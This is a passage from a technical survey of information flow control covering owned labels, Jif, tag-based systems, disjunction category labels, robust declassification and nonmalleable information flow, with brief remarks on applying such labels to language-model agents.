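Groups and roles use this relation too. If Amy and Bob belong to a group, each acts for the group and so can read whatever it may read and control whatever it owns. Carl may act for two roles, manager and doctor, and use one at a time so that he doesn't accidentally mix data from his two jobs. If the manager role acts for Amy and Bob, Carl does too.

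Managing these relations doesn't require a central administrator. A program needs q's authority to add p ≽ q, but not p's, because the change only gives p more power.

Under the acts-for relation, a principal must delegate all its powers or none. If Ana lets a colleague read documents on her behalf, the colleague also gains the power to release her data. Myers and Liskov suggest splitting the relation into separate powers to read and to declassify. Ren, Acay and Myers (2025) propose a framework in which a principal can delegate power over confidentiality and power over integrity separately.

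### When a label may change

Four changes to a label are always safe:

- **Remove a reader.** This cannot let anyone new read the data.
- **Add a policy.** All the old policies still apply.
- **Add a reader who acts for an existing reader.** The new reader could already read the data.
- **Replace an owner with a principal that acts for it.** The readers stay the same, and relaxing the policy later takes at least as much authority as before.

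A compiler needs a quick way to tell whether some series of these changes leads from one label to another. Let o(I) be the owner of policy I, and R(I) the set of its readers, including everyone who acts for a listed reader. The complete relabelling rule is:

I ⊑ J if and only if o(J) ≽ o(I) and R(J) ⊆ R(I)

L₁ ⊑ L₂ if and only if, for every policy I in L₁, there is a policy J in L₂ with I ⊑ J

The rule allows a relabelling if, for each policy in the old label, the new label has a policy that is at least as strict. The new policy's owner must be the old owner or act for the old owner, and the new policy must not permit any reader whom the old one excluded. Myers and Liskov report a proof that the rule allows every safe relabelling and no unsafe ones, given a formal definition of what labels mean.

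Myers's thesis has a medical example for trying out the rule. The records department of a health maintenance organisation (a company that arranges medical care) acts for each patient, and Dr B acts for the group "doctors".

| Old label | New label | Owner | Readers | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {patient: patient, doctors} | {records: Dr B} | records acts for the patient | Dr B acts for doctors | yes |
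| {patient: patient, doctors} | {patient: patient, Dr B; records: Dr B} | the first new policy has the same owner | the first new policy adds nobody | yes |
| {records: Dr B} | {patient: Dr B} | the patient does not act for records | no change | no |

In the second row, the first new policy is enough to satisfy the rule, and the extra policy can only restrict the data further.

The third relabelling fails even though Dr B is the only reader before and after it, because the patient would become the owner and could then add themselves as a reader. In the thesis, the organisation keeps some information from patients, and this relabelling would let them release it to themselves.

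For each old policy, the rule also requires a single new policy that covers it. It therefore rejects a change from {Ana: Ben} to {Ana: Ben, Chen; Ana: Ben, Dee}, even if nobody currently acts for both Chen and Dee and only Ben satisfies both new policies. If a manager who acts for both Chen and Dee joined later, the manager could read the data under the new label but not under the old one.

The rule rejects the change because a compiler may check a program long before it runs, when the principals that will exist at run time are still unknown. New acts-for relations cannot make an approved relabelling unsafe. Withdrawing a relation could, but Myers and Liskov assume that this rarely happens.

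### Joining labels

The join of two labels is the union of their policies:

{Bob: Bob} ⊔ {Amy: Amy, Bob} = {Bob: Bob; Amy: Amy, Bob}

The system can drop a policy if another one covers it. For example, {Amy: Bob} ⊔ {Amy: Bob, Carl} reduces to {Amy: Bob}.

In the 1997 version, a label had only one reader set per owner, so a join intersected the sets that belonged to the same owner. Joining {Ana: Ben, Chen} and {Ana: Ben, Dee} gave {Ana: Ben}. This is stricter than necessary because both original policies permit the manager who acts for Chen and Dee, but the joined label does not. The union keeps the two policies separate, so the manager can read the result.

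Labels that look different can place the same restrictions on data, as when one contains a redundant policy. Data can flow both ways between such labels, but Denning requires any two labels that allow this to be equal. The labels form a lattice if the system treats equivalent labels as the same label.

### What a reader set leaves out

In the label {o1: r1, r2; o2: r2, r3}, only o1's policy prevents r3 from reading the data. If o1 adds r3 to its policy, the label becomes {o1: r1, r2, r3; o2: r2, r3}, and r3 can read the data. o2 doesn't need to change its policy, which already lists r3.

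If the system had reduced the original label to the reader set {r2}, the label would still exclude r3, but nobody could tell from it whose consent was missing.

Adding a list of owners to the reader set does not help, as Myers observes in his thesis. Each of the following labels would reduce to the owners {o1, o2} and the reader set {r2}:

| Full label | Whose consent is missing for r3 |
|---|---|
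| {o1: r1, r2; o2: r2, r3} | o1 |
| {o1: r2, r3; o2: r1, r2} | o2 |
| {o1: r2; o2: r2} | both |

With only the reduced label, the system could require consent from both owners, which is safe but sometimes asks for permission that an owner has already given. If the system accepted consent from either owner, o2 could release data that o1 wanted to keep from r3.

The reader-set labels for agents, including those in *APPA* and those that Costa and colleagues use, record who may read the data but not who imposed that restriction.

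Suppose Ana owns file 1 in the running example and Ben owns file 2. With owners, the confidentiality label of the summary is:

{Ana: Ana, Ben, Chen; Ben: Ana, Ben, Dee}

The summary could go to Dee if Ana agreed, because Ben already permits Dee to read his file. It could go to Chen only if Ben agreed. The reader set {Ana, Ben} does not distinguish these cases. If the assistant emailed the summary to Chen with only Ana's approval, it would release Ben's material without his consent.

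The system could keep a separate list of sources and look up their owners when it needs approval. But it would have to carry this list through every summary and saved note, just as it carries the label.

Owners matter less when all the data belongs to one person. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* describes labels for an agent that protects a single data subject, who chooses which principals to trust. A reader set is then enough, because the same person would have to approve every release.

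### Bob's tax return

Myers and Liskov use a tax return to show how people who don't trust each other can share a program. Bob keeps his figures in a spreadsheet program he trusts. He completes his return with WebTax, a program from a firm called Preparer. WebTax relies on a private database, which might contain the firm's secret methods for reducing tax. Bob doesn't want WebTax to leak his figures, and Preparer doesn't want the database to leak.

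With access control alone, Bob would have to inspect WebTax's code for leaks. With labels that have owners, the calculation works as follows:

1. Bob labels his tax data {Bob: Bob} and sends it from the spreadsheet to WebTax.
2. WebTax reads the database, which has the label {Preparer: Preparer}.
3. WebTax combines the two. Its intermediate results get the label {Bob: Bob; Preparer: Preparer}.
4. WebTax completes the tax form, which has the same label as the intermediate results.
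5. A routine with Preparer's authority removes Preparer's policy from the form. The label is now {Bob: Bob}, so Bob can read the form.

Neither Bob nor Preparer can read the intermediate results, because each one's policy excludes the other. WebTax can still compute with them, because computing does not count as releasing data.

Suppose someone at Preparer has written WebTax to send Bob's figures to an outside server. The network connection has the label {}, and the system would have to check:

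{Bob: Bob} ⊑ {}

This fails because the empty label has no policy to cover Bob's. WebTax cannot remove Bob's policy either, because Bob has not given it his authority. The finished form keeps Bob's policy after step 5, so it has the same protection.

The form may still reveal something about the database. Bob could submit many invented returns and work out Preparer's methods from the results. The labels do not measure this leak, so Preparer must decide whether it is acceptable. One solution is to charge more for each form than the information in it is worth.

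Preparer can also limit the damage from programming errors by giving its authority only to the short routine that releases the form. The rest of WebTax then cannot release the database by accident. Myers adds in his thesis that outsiders should not be able to call this routine directly, because Bob might use it to release other data that Preparer owns.

In earlier systems, releasing the form would have required a program with the authority of someone everyone trusted. Here Preparer removes only its own policy, so Bob does not have to trust Preparer's judgement about what to release. The same approach would work for two companies that want an agent to compare their confidential documents, provided both trust the system running the agent.

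### Printers, screens and networks

An output channel is a route by which data leaves the system, such as a printer or a network connection. Each channel has a label, and a program may write a value to the channel only if the value's label may flow to the channel's label.

The channel's label must be accurate. If everyone in an office can pick up pages from a printer, the printer's label must list all of them or a group that includes them. When two computers exchange data, the labels at both ends of the connection must correspond. Otherwise, a program could remove a restriction by sending data to the other computer and back.

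In 1997, Myers and Liskov left the labelling of channels to trusted code and ignored owners when checking a write. By 2000, a channel's label had owners too. Suppose the display in Dr B's office has the label {records: Dr B}, meaning that the records department vouches that only Dr B sees the screen. The patient's data may appear on it because the records department acts for the patient (see the first row of the relabelling table). If someone has not authorised the department to act for them, their data may not appear on the screen, even if they permit Dr B to read it.

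Therefore, nobody has to certify the display on everyone's behalf. To create a channel with label L, a programmer starts with one labelled {} and adds a procedure that removes L from data before writing it. Only a principal that can act for every owner in L may install this procedure.

An agent's email tool usually works more simply, checking everyone's data against one list of recipients. An owner who distrusts that list can't require a different one.

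### Integrity policies with owners

An integrity policy also has an owner, but it lists writers instead of readers. In the policy {o: w1, w2}, o guarantees that only w1 and w2 have affected the data. If a label has several policies, each is an independent guarantee.

The empty label {} offers no guarantee, so it is the most restrictive integrity label. Data with this label may go only to places that require no guarantee. For confidentiality, {} is the least restrictive label.

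Myers and Liskov consider a variable that requires the guarantee {o: w1, w2}. Assume that none of the writers acts for another.

| Label of the value | Accepted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| {o: w1} | yes | o guarantees that only w1 affected it |
| {o: w1, w3} | no | w3 may have affected it |
| {o: w1; p: w3} | yes | o's guarantee is sufficient |

In the last row, o and p disagree about who affected the value. The variable requires a guarantee only from o, so p's opinion makes no difference. Costa and colleagues describe writer sets without owners, which cannot record such a disagreement.

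The relabelling rule for integrity is the reverse of the confidentiality rule. Adding a writer or removing a guarantee is safe because either change makes the data less trusted. The rule also allows replacing a writer with a principal that the writer acts for, and adding a copy of a guarantee under a less powerful owner.

When a program combines data, the result keeps only the guarantees that hold for all the inputs. For example:

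{Ana: Ben} ⊔ {Ana: Dee} = {Ana: Ben, Dee}

Ana has vouched for both inputs, so her guarantee for the result lists the writers of both. If Ana has vouched for only one input and Chen for only the other, neither has vouched for all of the data, so {Ana: Ben} ⊔ {Chen: Dee} = {} unless both act for the same principal.

Code can also damage integrity without reading untrusted data. For example, a function meant to add two numbers might return the wrong sum. Myers and Liskov therefore give each function an integrity label and join it with the labels of the function's inputs.

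Labels with owners would be useful for language models, because people differ in how far they trust a model's summaries. Ana could accept the model as a writer while Ben does not. A summary could then go to a place that requires Ana's guarantee, but not to one that requires Ben's. A system with only the labels "trusted" and "untrusted" would have to use one label for both of them.

SCIF, a smart contract language from Cornell University, uses owned integrity labels. In an example from SCIF's *Label Model*, `uint{owner} trustedCounter` declares a counter whose integrity the principal `owner` trusts.

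### What Jif checks before and during a run

Myers built the model into an extension of Java, which he called JFlow and later renamed Jif. A programmer can add a label to a type, so `int{Ana: Ben} x` declares a whole number that Ana owns and Ben may read. The compiler checks the labels, then removes most of them and produces an ordinary Java program, which therefore does little extra work when it runs (Myers 1999, *JFlow*).

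| Question | When Jif checks |
|---|---|
| May this value go into this variable? | compile time |
| Could this branch reveal a secret? | compile time |
| Does this code have the authority to relax this policy? | compile time, with run-time tests where needed |
| Does one principal currently act for another? | run time |
| May a value go here if its label is unknown until the program runs? | run time |

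For branches, the compiler uses a program-counter label like Fenton's, but it works the label out before the program runs.

Some label checks have to wait until the program runs. In a bank's software, for example, each account belongs to a different customer, and the programmer can't list all the customers in the code. Jif lets the program store the customer as a value and use it as the owner in the account's label. The program can also test a label while it runs and choose a branch based on the result.

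Such a test can itself leak information, because which branch runs reveals something about the label. The compiler therefore gives the stored label a label of its own and adds that to the program-counter label inside the branch. If the branch could then cause a forbidden flow, the compiler rejects the program.

Myers and Liskov illustrate Jif with a method that checks passwords. It compares a user's guess with a stored list and returns true or false. The list belongs to the principal `root`. Because the answer depends on the list, the answer also has `root`'s policy, which prevents the user from seeing it. The method uses `root`'s authority to remove the policy before returning the answer.

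Each guess leaks a little information, since even a wrong one rules out a password. With a million equally likely passwords, the first guess reveals about 0.00002 bits on average. The programmer has to decide whether this leak is acceptable, because Jif checks only whether the method has the authority to release the answer.

As of 2000, Myers and Liskov had not proved that Jif enforced noninterference, because features such as objects and inheritance made a proof difficult. They also excluded programs that run several tasks at once, to avoid some timing leaks.

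### Who controls the computer?

A serious objection is that labels work only on a computer that enforces them. If WebTax runs on Bob's machine, he can copy the database straight from memory, and if it runs on Preparer's, Preparer can copy Bob's tax data. The model is for people who don't trust each other, yet they must all trust the same hardware, operating system, login system and compiler.

Myers and Liskov accept this requirement and try to reduce what people have to trust. For example, a separate checker could verify the compiler's output, so nobody would have to trust the compiler. Bob still has to trust the platform, but not WebTax.

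In his thesis, Myers suggests that a neutral company could run the computer and charge for the service. Bob and Preparer would each send it their data. This brings back a central party, but with a narrower job than the authority in a military system. The company has to enforce the labels correctly, while the owners still decide what to release. A dishonest operator could read everything, so the arrangement works only if Bob and Preparer can find a company they both trust.

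### The work of writing labels

Programmers may also object to the extra work of writing labels. Myers and Liskov's first password checker, in 1997, had explicit labels throughout, and they called its annotations "onerous". They proposed that the compiler work out the labels of local variables from how the program uses them.

The Jif version of the password checker needs only three annotations: a label on the stored passwords, a statement that the code has `root`'s authority, and the instruction that releases the answer. Jif can also compile one method for use with many labels, so programmers don't have to write a separate version for each. Myers concluded in his thesis that annotating programs was "not onerous".

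The password checker shows that inference can remove most of the labels from a short method, but it is weak evidence about large programs, especially as the language's designers chose the example. The method also had to handle two kinds of error that could never occur, because the compiler couldn't prove they were impossible. In 2000, Myers and Liskov still wanted more experience with practical applications.

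Inference also cannot determine who owns an agent's inputs, such as documents, messages and saved notes. Many file systems record an owner for each file, which would help. But notes from a meeting between two companies may contain secrets from both, and a compiler cannot determine from the text which company should control each passage.

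## Who may declassify

Suppose the two companies in that meeting, Oak and Pine, agree that they both own the notes. Each has restricted access to the two companies, but an outside auditor now needs to read the notes. Someone has to declassify them, and systems differ in whose permission is required.

### One trusted program

Classical multilevel systems leave the release to a trusted subject, a program with the authority of a principal that everyone trusts. The program might belong to a joint release office, which would copy the notes to where the auditor can read them. Myers and Liskov point out that such releases happen outside the label model, so the labels on the notes don't limit what the program releases.

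Their main objection is that Oak and Pine may have no principal they both trust. An attacker who takes over the program could also release everything it can read, including documents unrelated to the joint project. On the other hand, one program is easy to find and review, and it can still release the notes if Pine goes out of business and nobody is left to give consent.

### Each owner relaxes its own policy

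In the decentralised label model, the notes have the label:

{Oak: Oak, Pine; Pine: Oak, Pine}

Every program runs with an authority, the set of principals on whose behalf it may act. It may relax or remove a policy only if its authority covers the owner. Myers and Liskov express this as a single rule. Let L_A be a label with one policy {p: } for each principal p in the program's authority. The program may change label L₁ to L₂ if:

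L₁ ⊑ L₂ ⊔ L_A

The rule uses the ordinary relabelling test, in which each policy on the left needs a policy on the right that is at least as strict. The policy {Oak: } permits no readers, so it is at least as strict as any of Oak's policies. A program with Oak's authority therefore passes the test for all of Oak's policies, whatever L₂ contains. Unless Oak acts for Pine, {Oak: } does not count as at least as strict as Pine's policy, so L₂ has to keep Pine's policy or replace it with a stricter one.

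The table applies the rule to the notes, assuming that neither company acts for the other.

| Authority | New label | Allowed? | Can the auditor read the notes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | {Oak: Oak, Pine, Auditor; Pine: Oak, Pine} | yes | no, Pine's policy still applies |
| Oak | {Pine: Oak, Pine} | yes | no, for the same reason |
| Oak | {Oak: Oak, Pine, Auditor; Pine: Oak, Pine, Auditor} | no | – |
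| Oak and Pine | {Oak: Oak, Pine, Auditor; Pine: Oak, Pine, Auditor} | yes | yes |

No single program needs both companies' authority. Oak's release program can make the change in the first row, and Pine's can then add the auditor to the remaining policy. Each company can write and inspect its own program without trusting the other's.

A medical study example in Myers and Liskov's 1997 paper uses four such releases in a row. Researchers want to analyse patients' records with a statistics package that another group owns.

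| Release | Authority | Old label | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program removes the patient's name and other identifying details | patient | {patient: patient, hospital} | {researchers: patient, researchers} |
| The researchers send the records to the package | researchers | {researchers: patient, researchers} | {researchers: researchers, package} |
| The package returns its results | package | {researchers: researchers, package; package: package} | {researchers: researchers, package} |
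| The researchers publish | researchers | {researchers: researchers, package} | {} |

In the third release, the package's owners remove only their own policy, which protected their statistical database. They can't publish the patients' data, because the researchers' policy remains.

The first release replaces the patient's policy with one that the researchers own, so the later releases do not need the patient's consent. Myers and Liskov consider publication acceptable if the study has so many patients that nobody can work out facts about an individual from the result. The labels do not enforce this condition, so the rule would allow the same four releases if the study had only two patients.

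### Tags and the capability to remove them

Three research operating systems, Asbestos (2005), HiStar (2006) and Flume (2007), take a different approach. In Flume's terms, a confidentiality label is a set of tags, and any program can create a tag. The creator receives a capability to remove the tag, which is an unforgeable right that the operating system tracks. The creator can pass this capability to other programs.

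Suppose Oak has created the tag `oak` and Pine the tag `pine`, and the notes have both. A program that reads the notes takes on both tags. An ordinary network connection has no tags, so the program can send data over it only after removing both, which takes both capabilities. If it has only Oak's, it can remove only `oak`, which leaves it with {pine}.

So far this works like the decentralised label model, but a tag is only an identifier and doesn't list any readers. When Oak's program removes `oak`, it lifts Oak's restriction for everyone. If Oak wants to admit only the auditor, the program has to control where the untagged copy goes.

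However, delegation can be more precise with tags than in the decentralised label model. Oak can create a tag for each project and give an archivist the capability for one of them. Under the label model, a principal that acts for Oak gets all of Oak's powers, so Oak would need a separate principal for each project.

### Privileges as formulas

Stefan, Russo and colleagues (2011), in *Disjunction Category Labels*, replace lists and tags with logical formulas. According to the documentation on Hackage, an archive of software for the programming language Haskell, each label contains one formula for secrecy and one for integrity. The secrecy formula gives the combinations of principals that may make the data public. With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the companies could choose among several arrangements:

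| Secrecy formula | Who can make the notes public |
|---|---|
| Oak ∧ Pine | both companies together |
| Oak ∨ Pine | either company alone |
| (Oak ∨ Mediator) ∧ (Pine ∨ Mediator) | the mediator alone, or both companies together |
| (Oak ∨ Pine) ∧ (Oak ∨ Mediator) ∧ (Pine ∨ Mediator) | any two of the three |

A program's privilege is also a formula. A program with privilege P may change the secrecy formula from S to T when P ∧ T implies S. For example, Oak's program may change Oak ∧ Pine to Pine, because P ∧ T is then Oak ∧ Pine, which is the same as S. It cannot make the notes public, because Oak alone does not imply Oak ∧ Pine.

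The third and fourth formulas in the table are useful for settling disputes. In the decentralised label model, a mediator acting alone could release the notes only with authority to act for both companies, which would also allow the mediator to release all their other data. With these formulas, the mediator has power only over documents whose formulas mention the mediator. Stefan and colleagues' system also needs no central hierarchy of principals.

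These formulas do not separate readers from owners, though. Hackage's *DCLabel Core* calls each group of principals joined by "or" a category. A secrecy category determines who may read or pass on the data, and its members all own it. To let the auditor read the notes, the companies could change the formula to (Oak ∨ Auditor) ∧ (Pine ∨ Auditor). But the auditor's privilege implies this formula, so the auditor could then also publish the notes. The decentralised label model keeps readers and owners separate, so Oak and Pine can let the auditor read the notes without letting the auditor publish them.

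### Delegation, revocation and stolen authority

The table compares the four approaches for the notes. In the rows for disjunction category labels, the secrecy formula is Oak ∧ Pine.

| | Who can release the notes | How to delegate the right | How to take it back | What an attacker can leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted subject | the trusted program | make another program trusted | remove that program's trusted status | everything the trusted program can read |
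| Decentralised labels | code with Oak's authority and code with Pine's | let another principal act for the owner | withdraw the acts-for relation | with Oak's authority, data that only Oak restricts |
| Tags | holders of both removal capabilities | pass on a capability | difficult once the recipient has passed it on, but new data can have a new tag | with one capability, data that has only that tag |
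| Disjunction category labels | holders of both privileges | pass on the privilege or a weaker one | needs a mechanism outside the formulas | with Oak's privilege, data whose formula Oak alone implies |

In every system except the first, an attacker who takes over Oak's release program can't publish the notes, because Pine's restriction remains. The attacker could still publish Oak's own trade secrets, so Oak has good reason to give its authority to as little code as possible.

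Revoking a right affects only future releases. Changing a label or capability cannot retrieve notes the auditor has already downloaded.

In Vaughan and Zdancewic's *A Cryptographic Decentralized Label Model* (2007), a program with Oak's authority can use Oak's private key to sign and decrypt data. This authority is hard to revoke because anyone who has copied the key keeps that power until Oak switches to a new one, and can still decrypt old copies of data encrypted with the previous key afterwards.

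Encryption also lets a program send confidential data through a public place. In Vaughan and Zdancewic's example, a program encrypts and signs a private note before storing it in a publicly readable database. The encrypted note counts as public, but its label determines which keys can decrypt it.

Vaughan and Zdancewic also assume that principals may pool their keys, so a group can read the data if every owner permits at least one member of the group. Oak and Pine can therefore jointly read data labelled {Oak: Oak; Pine: Pine}, which neither can read under Myers and Liskov's rules.

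### What, who, where and when

All four approaches specify who may release data. Andrei Sabelfeld and David Sands, in a survey of declassification, list this as one of four dimensions. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic (2006), in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, use the survey to place their own work. For the notes, the dimensions could give these rules:

| Dimension | Possible rule for the notes |
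|---|---|
| What information goes out | the agreed budget, but not the staff salaries |
| Who releases it | Oak and Pine together |
| Where in the system this happens | only in the legal department's release program |
| When it happens | only after both companies have signed the contract |

A release can satisfy one rule and break another. Oak and Pine's programs might both approve the release of the notes but fail to remove the salaries. The release program might remove the salaries correctly but run a week before the contract is signed.

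The policy for Rushby's encryption device, described earlier, mainly concerns where information is released, because all message bodies must pass through one component. The problem with the two averages that together reveal Dee's salary is what they release, regardless of who publishes them.

Deciding who may declassify data takes more than checking authority, because an attacker who has no authority may be able to influence a program that has it.

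### A release that an outsider controls

Suppose that this program runs with the authority of both Oak and Pine:

```
if approved then
    released := declassify(notes)
```

The rule L₁ ⊑ L₂ ⊔ L_A allows the release, because L_A contains a policy for each company. But if `approved` comes from a web form that anyone can fill in, an outsider with no authority can tick the box and use the companies' authority to read the notes.

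An attacker who could instead change `notes` could copy the confidential notes of a different meeting into that variable, and the program would release those. This is called a laundering attack. It works even if the companies approved the release themselves, because they approved a different document.

Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers introduced robust declassification in 2001 to prevent both attacks. A program may release information, but an attacker must not be able to influence whether it does so or what it releases. An active attacker, who can change untrusted data or code, therefore learns no more than a passive one, who only watches the program run.

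Myers and colleagues turn this into a test on programs. Let c[a] be the program after an attacker has made the changes a, and let ≈ mean that two results look the same to the attacker. For any secrets s and t and any attacks a and a′:

if c[a](s) ≈ c[a](t), then c[a′](s) ≈ c[a′](t)

The test requires that if one attack cannot distinguish two secrets, no other attack can. The comparison for the first attack requires both runs to finish, and the one for the other attack ignores pairs in which either run does not. Otherwise, an attacker could make a sound program fail the test by making it loop forever, which reveals nothing.

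The test compares four runs, one for each combination of two secrets and two attacks. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* (Kanniwadi and Myers, 2026) shows all four with the statement `p := u * s`, which multiplies a secret s by an untrusted number u and makes the result public.

| | Result if s is 3 | Result if s is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker leaves u at 0 | 0 | 0 |
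| Attacker sets u to 1 | 3 | 5 |

The attacker learns nothing from the first row but learns the secret from the second, so the statement is not robust.

A robust program can still release too much. The companies' program would still be robust if it published the notes every time it ran, as long as no outsider could change the notes. Robustness means that a reviewer only has to consider what the program releases when nobody attacks it, but the reviewer must still decide whether that release is acceptable.

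### Checking for robustness

Myers and colleagues give a compiler rule that guarantees robustness. A program may declassify data only if both the data and the program-counter label are trusted. The first condition prevents laundering, and the second prevents an attacker from controlling whether the release happens. The compiler would reject the companies' program because `approved` is untrusted, which makes the program-counter label untrusted inside the branch.

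Every program the compiler accepts is provably robust. The proof assumes that the attacker can insert code at marked places in the program, but that this code contains no declassification, because an attacker who could declassify data directly would not need to influence anyone else's release.

The compiler also rejects some harmless programs. If both branches of a conditional release the same notes, an attacker who controls the condition gains nothing, but the compiler still rejects the program because the program counter is untrusted.

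### Owners who suspect each other

The compiler rule depends on who the attacker is, but Oak and Pine may each regard the other as a possible attacker. Chong and Myers, in *Decentralized Robustness*, therefore require a release to be robust from every principal's point of view and against every other principal.

Take one principal's view. Let R be the people who may read the data before the release, R′ those who may read it afterwards, and W those who may have influenced the data or the decision to release it. The condition is:

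R′ ∩ W ⊆ R

Anyone who influenced the release and can read the result must already have been able to read the data. For the notes, R contains Oak and Pine, and R′ also contains the auditor. If only Oak and Pine influenced the release, it may go ahead. If the auditor chose which notes to release, W also contains the auditor, and the condition fails.

A compiler can't always check this directly, because it doesn't know which principals will act for others when the program runs. Chong and Myers therefore convert the writers in an integrity label into the readers of a confidentiality label. The compiler can then use the same order as for any other flow. Let L₁ and L₂ be the labels before and after the release, and P the program-counter label. If r( ) stands for this conversion, the compiler checks:

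L₁ ⊑ L₂ ⊔ r(L₁) and L₁ ⊑ L₂ ⊔ r(P)

This check is stricter than the condition on sets. Suppose a supplier influenced the release of the notes but can't read them afterwards. The condition on sets would allow the release, since the supplier is not in R′. The compiler would still reject it, because someone who acts for both the supplier and the auditor might join later, and that person would have both influenced the release and gained access through it.

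Chong and Myers test their approach on a program that runs ten auctions in a row. Alice and Bob each submit a secret bid, and the program opens both bids and works out the winner. Alice worries that Bob might get her bid opened before he submits his own, which would let him win by the smallest possible margin. She also worries that he might replace the contents of her bid with another secret of hers, such as her credit card number or her bid for the next auction.

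According to the labels in the program, only the auctioneer could have influenced the bids or the decision to open them. The auctioneer can already read both bids, so the condition holds and neither of Bob's attacks can work. Alice still has to trust the auctioneer, but she and Bob don't have to trust each other.

### When outsiders are meant to choose

Some useful programs are meant to let an outsider influence a release. In another of Chong and Myers's examples, a user pays a fee and chooses one of two files to download. The user's choice determines which file the program declassifies, so the program is not robust.

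Myers and colleagues therefore define a weaker property, qualified robustness. The programmer explicitly endorses the user's choice, and the test treats an endorsed value as if it could have been anything, so an attacker gains no advantage in the test by choosing a particular value. A program passes if attackers can influence its releases only through endorsed values.

How much protection this gives depends on what the programmer endorses. If the user can pick only file 1 or file 2, the program releases one of two files that their owner was willing to sell. If the programmer instead endorses a file name that the user typed, without checking it against a list, the user can download any file that the program can declassify, and the program can still have qualified robustness. Every endorsement therefore needs its own justification, as every declassification does.

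### Endorsing data that its author could not read

*Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) illustrates a further weakness of endorsement with a sealed-bid auction. Alice and Bob send their bids to an auctioneer they both trust. As a precaution, the designer labels the bids so that neither bidder can read either one, and only Alice and Bob together can release them.

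1. Alice sends a bid of 100.
2. The auctioneer endorses it, so that Alice can't change it any more, and broadcasts it. Bob receives the bid but can't read it.
3. Bob sets his own bid to Alice's bid plus 1. The system allows this because the result has the same strict confidentiality label as Alice's bid.
4. The auctioneer endorses Bob's bid.
5. The auctioneer declassifies both bids, and Bob wins with 101.

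The final release passes the check for robust declassification because both bids are trusted by then. The mistake was in step 4, where the auctioneer treated the bid as Bob's own choice although it depended on a secret that Bob couldn't read.

In step 3, Bob changes data that he cannot see. Kanniwadi and Myers compare this to a Unix program that has permission to write to a file but not to read it, and can still fill the file's first page with zeros. They call this kind of change mauling, a term from cryptography, where some encryption schemes let an attacker alter a hidden message in a predictable way without decrypting it.

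Cecchetti and colleagues add a rule called transparent endorsement, which lets a program endorse data only if the people who may have written it could also read it. Bob could not read a bid with the strict label, so the auctioneer may not endorse it. The solution is to loosen the labels so that Alice can read her own bid and Bob can read his. The auctioneer may then endorse both. The auction is more secure with these looser labels, because Bob can no longer copy Alice's bid into his, which would move her secret to a place he can read.

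The same mistake can defeat a password checker. Suppose the checker gives the user's guess the same secret label as the stored password. A faulty or malicious part of the program can then pass the stored password itself as the guess. The checker endorses it, finds that it matches and lets in a user who doesn't know the password. Transparent endorsement prevents this because the guess must have a label that lets the user read it, and the stored password can't flow to data with that label.

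Cecchetti and colleagues also discuss an older example by Wittbold and Johnson, in which a program releases a secret that it was never meant to handle. The program picks a random bit x and shows it to an agent H, who has access to secrets. H replies with a bit y, and the program publishes x ⊕ y, which is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ. The random bit is supposed to conceal y. But H also knows another secret, z, and can reply with y = z ⊕ x:

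| Secret z | Random bit x | H's reply y | Published bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The published bit always equals z. The program must endorse H's reply before releasing anything that depends on it, and the rule on endorsement forbids endorsing the reply because it is both secret and untrusted.

### Nonmalleable information flow

Cecchetti and colleagues call the combination of robust declassification and transparent endorsement nonmalleable information flow. The first rule allows declassification only of data that the attacker could not have influenced, and the second allows endorsement only of data that the attacker could have read.

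The program therefore can't declassify data that the attacker may have influenced but can't read, because the data is untrusted, and can't endorse it, because it is secret. In the diagram of four combined labels, this data is at the top, labelled (untrusted, secret), and has to stay there. Cecchetti and colleagues prove this for a small programming language whose compiler applies both rules. They treat any group of colluding principals as a possible attacker.

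According to Cecchetti and colleagues, all earlier models that allowed declassification and endorsement had the auction problem. These include the decentralised label model, although they think it could easily adopt the new rule.

### Comparing attackers

The 2017 definition relies on a record of every declassification and endorsement during a run, so a program that leaks nothing can violate it. Suppose someone changes the insecure auction to always return 0. Bob can still copy Alice's bid, but doing so doesn't affect the result. The program still violates the old definition because the endorsements appear in the record.

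Kanniwadi and Myers replace these records with a comparison between attackers, an approach they take from cryptography. A program is secure if, for every attacker, some weaker attacker could produce the same outputs and learn the same information. Each property corresponds to a different weaker attacker:

| Property | May the weaker attacker read public data? | May it change untrusted data? |
|---|---|---|
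| Noninterference | no | no |
| Robust declassification | yes | no |
| Transparent endorsement | no | yes, but only to values it supplies itself |
| Nonmalleable information flow | yes | yes, but only to values it supplies itself |

The auction fails the last test because, when Bob must supply his own number, he cannot always bid exactly one more than Alice. The version that always returns 0 passes.

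The new definition also deals more simply with attackers whose actions reduce what they learn. For example, suppose a program with a secret s and a public output p sets p to u1 if s is true and to 1 − u2 if s is false. The attacker controls u1 and u2, which both start at 0. An attacker who does nothing sees p = 0 if s is true and p = 1 if it is false, and so learns the secret. An attacker who sets u1 to 1 sees p = 1 in both cases and learns nothing.

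The test with four runs rejects this program because one attack reveals nothing while another reveals s, even though nobody gains anything by interfering. Cecchetti and colleagues had to add complicated conditions to exclude such inept attackers. The program passes under the new definition because a passive attacker already knows s and can imitate any active one.

Kanniwadi and Myers also prove that if a program passes their compiler's checks, every attack on it has the same effect as one by an attacker who can only supply values where the program endorses data and read results where it declassifies data. A reviewer can therefore examine only those statements. The Rocq theorem prover has checked the proof, but the proof covers a small language with assignments, branches, loops and outputs, so it doesn't automatically carry over to a full language like Jif.

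Suppose a program lets the auditor pick one section of Oak and Pine's notes. The reviewer would examine the line that endorses the auditor's choice and the line that declassifies the section. For the endorsement, the reviewer would check that the auditor can pick only from sections both companies have agreed to share. For the declassification, the reviewer would have to read those sections, because none of these properties shows whether any of them contains a salary.

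## Release decisions in language-model systems

Oak and Pine each gave their authority to a short release routine that somebody could read and check. An agent's planner is a language model, which nobody can check that way, so agent developers have tried leaving release decisions to trusted code, the system's operator, the user or a second model.

### Code that releases one value

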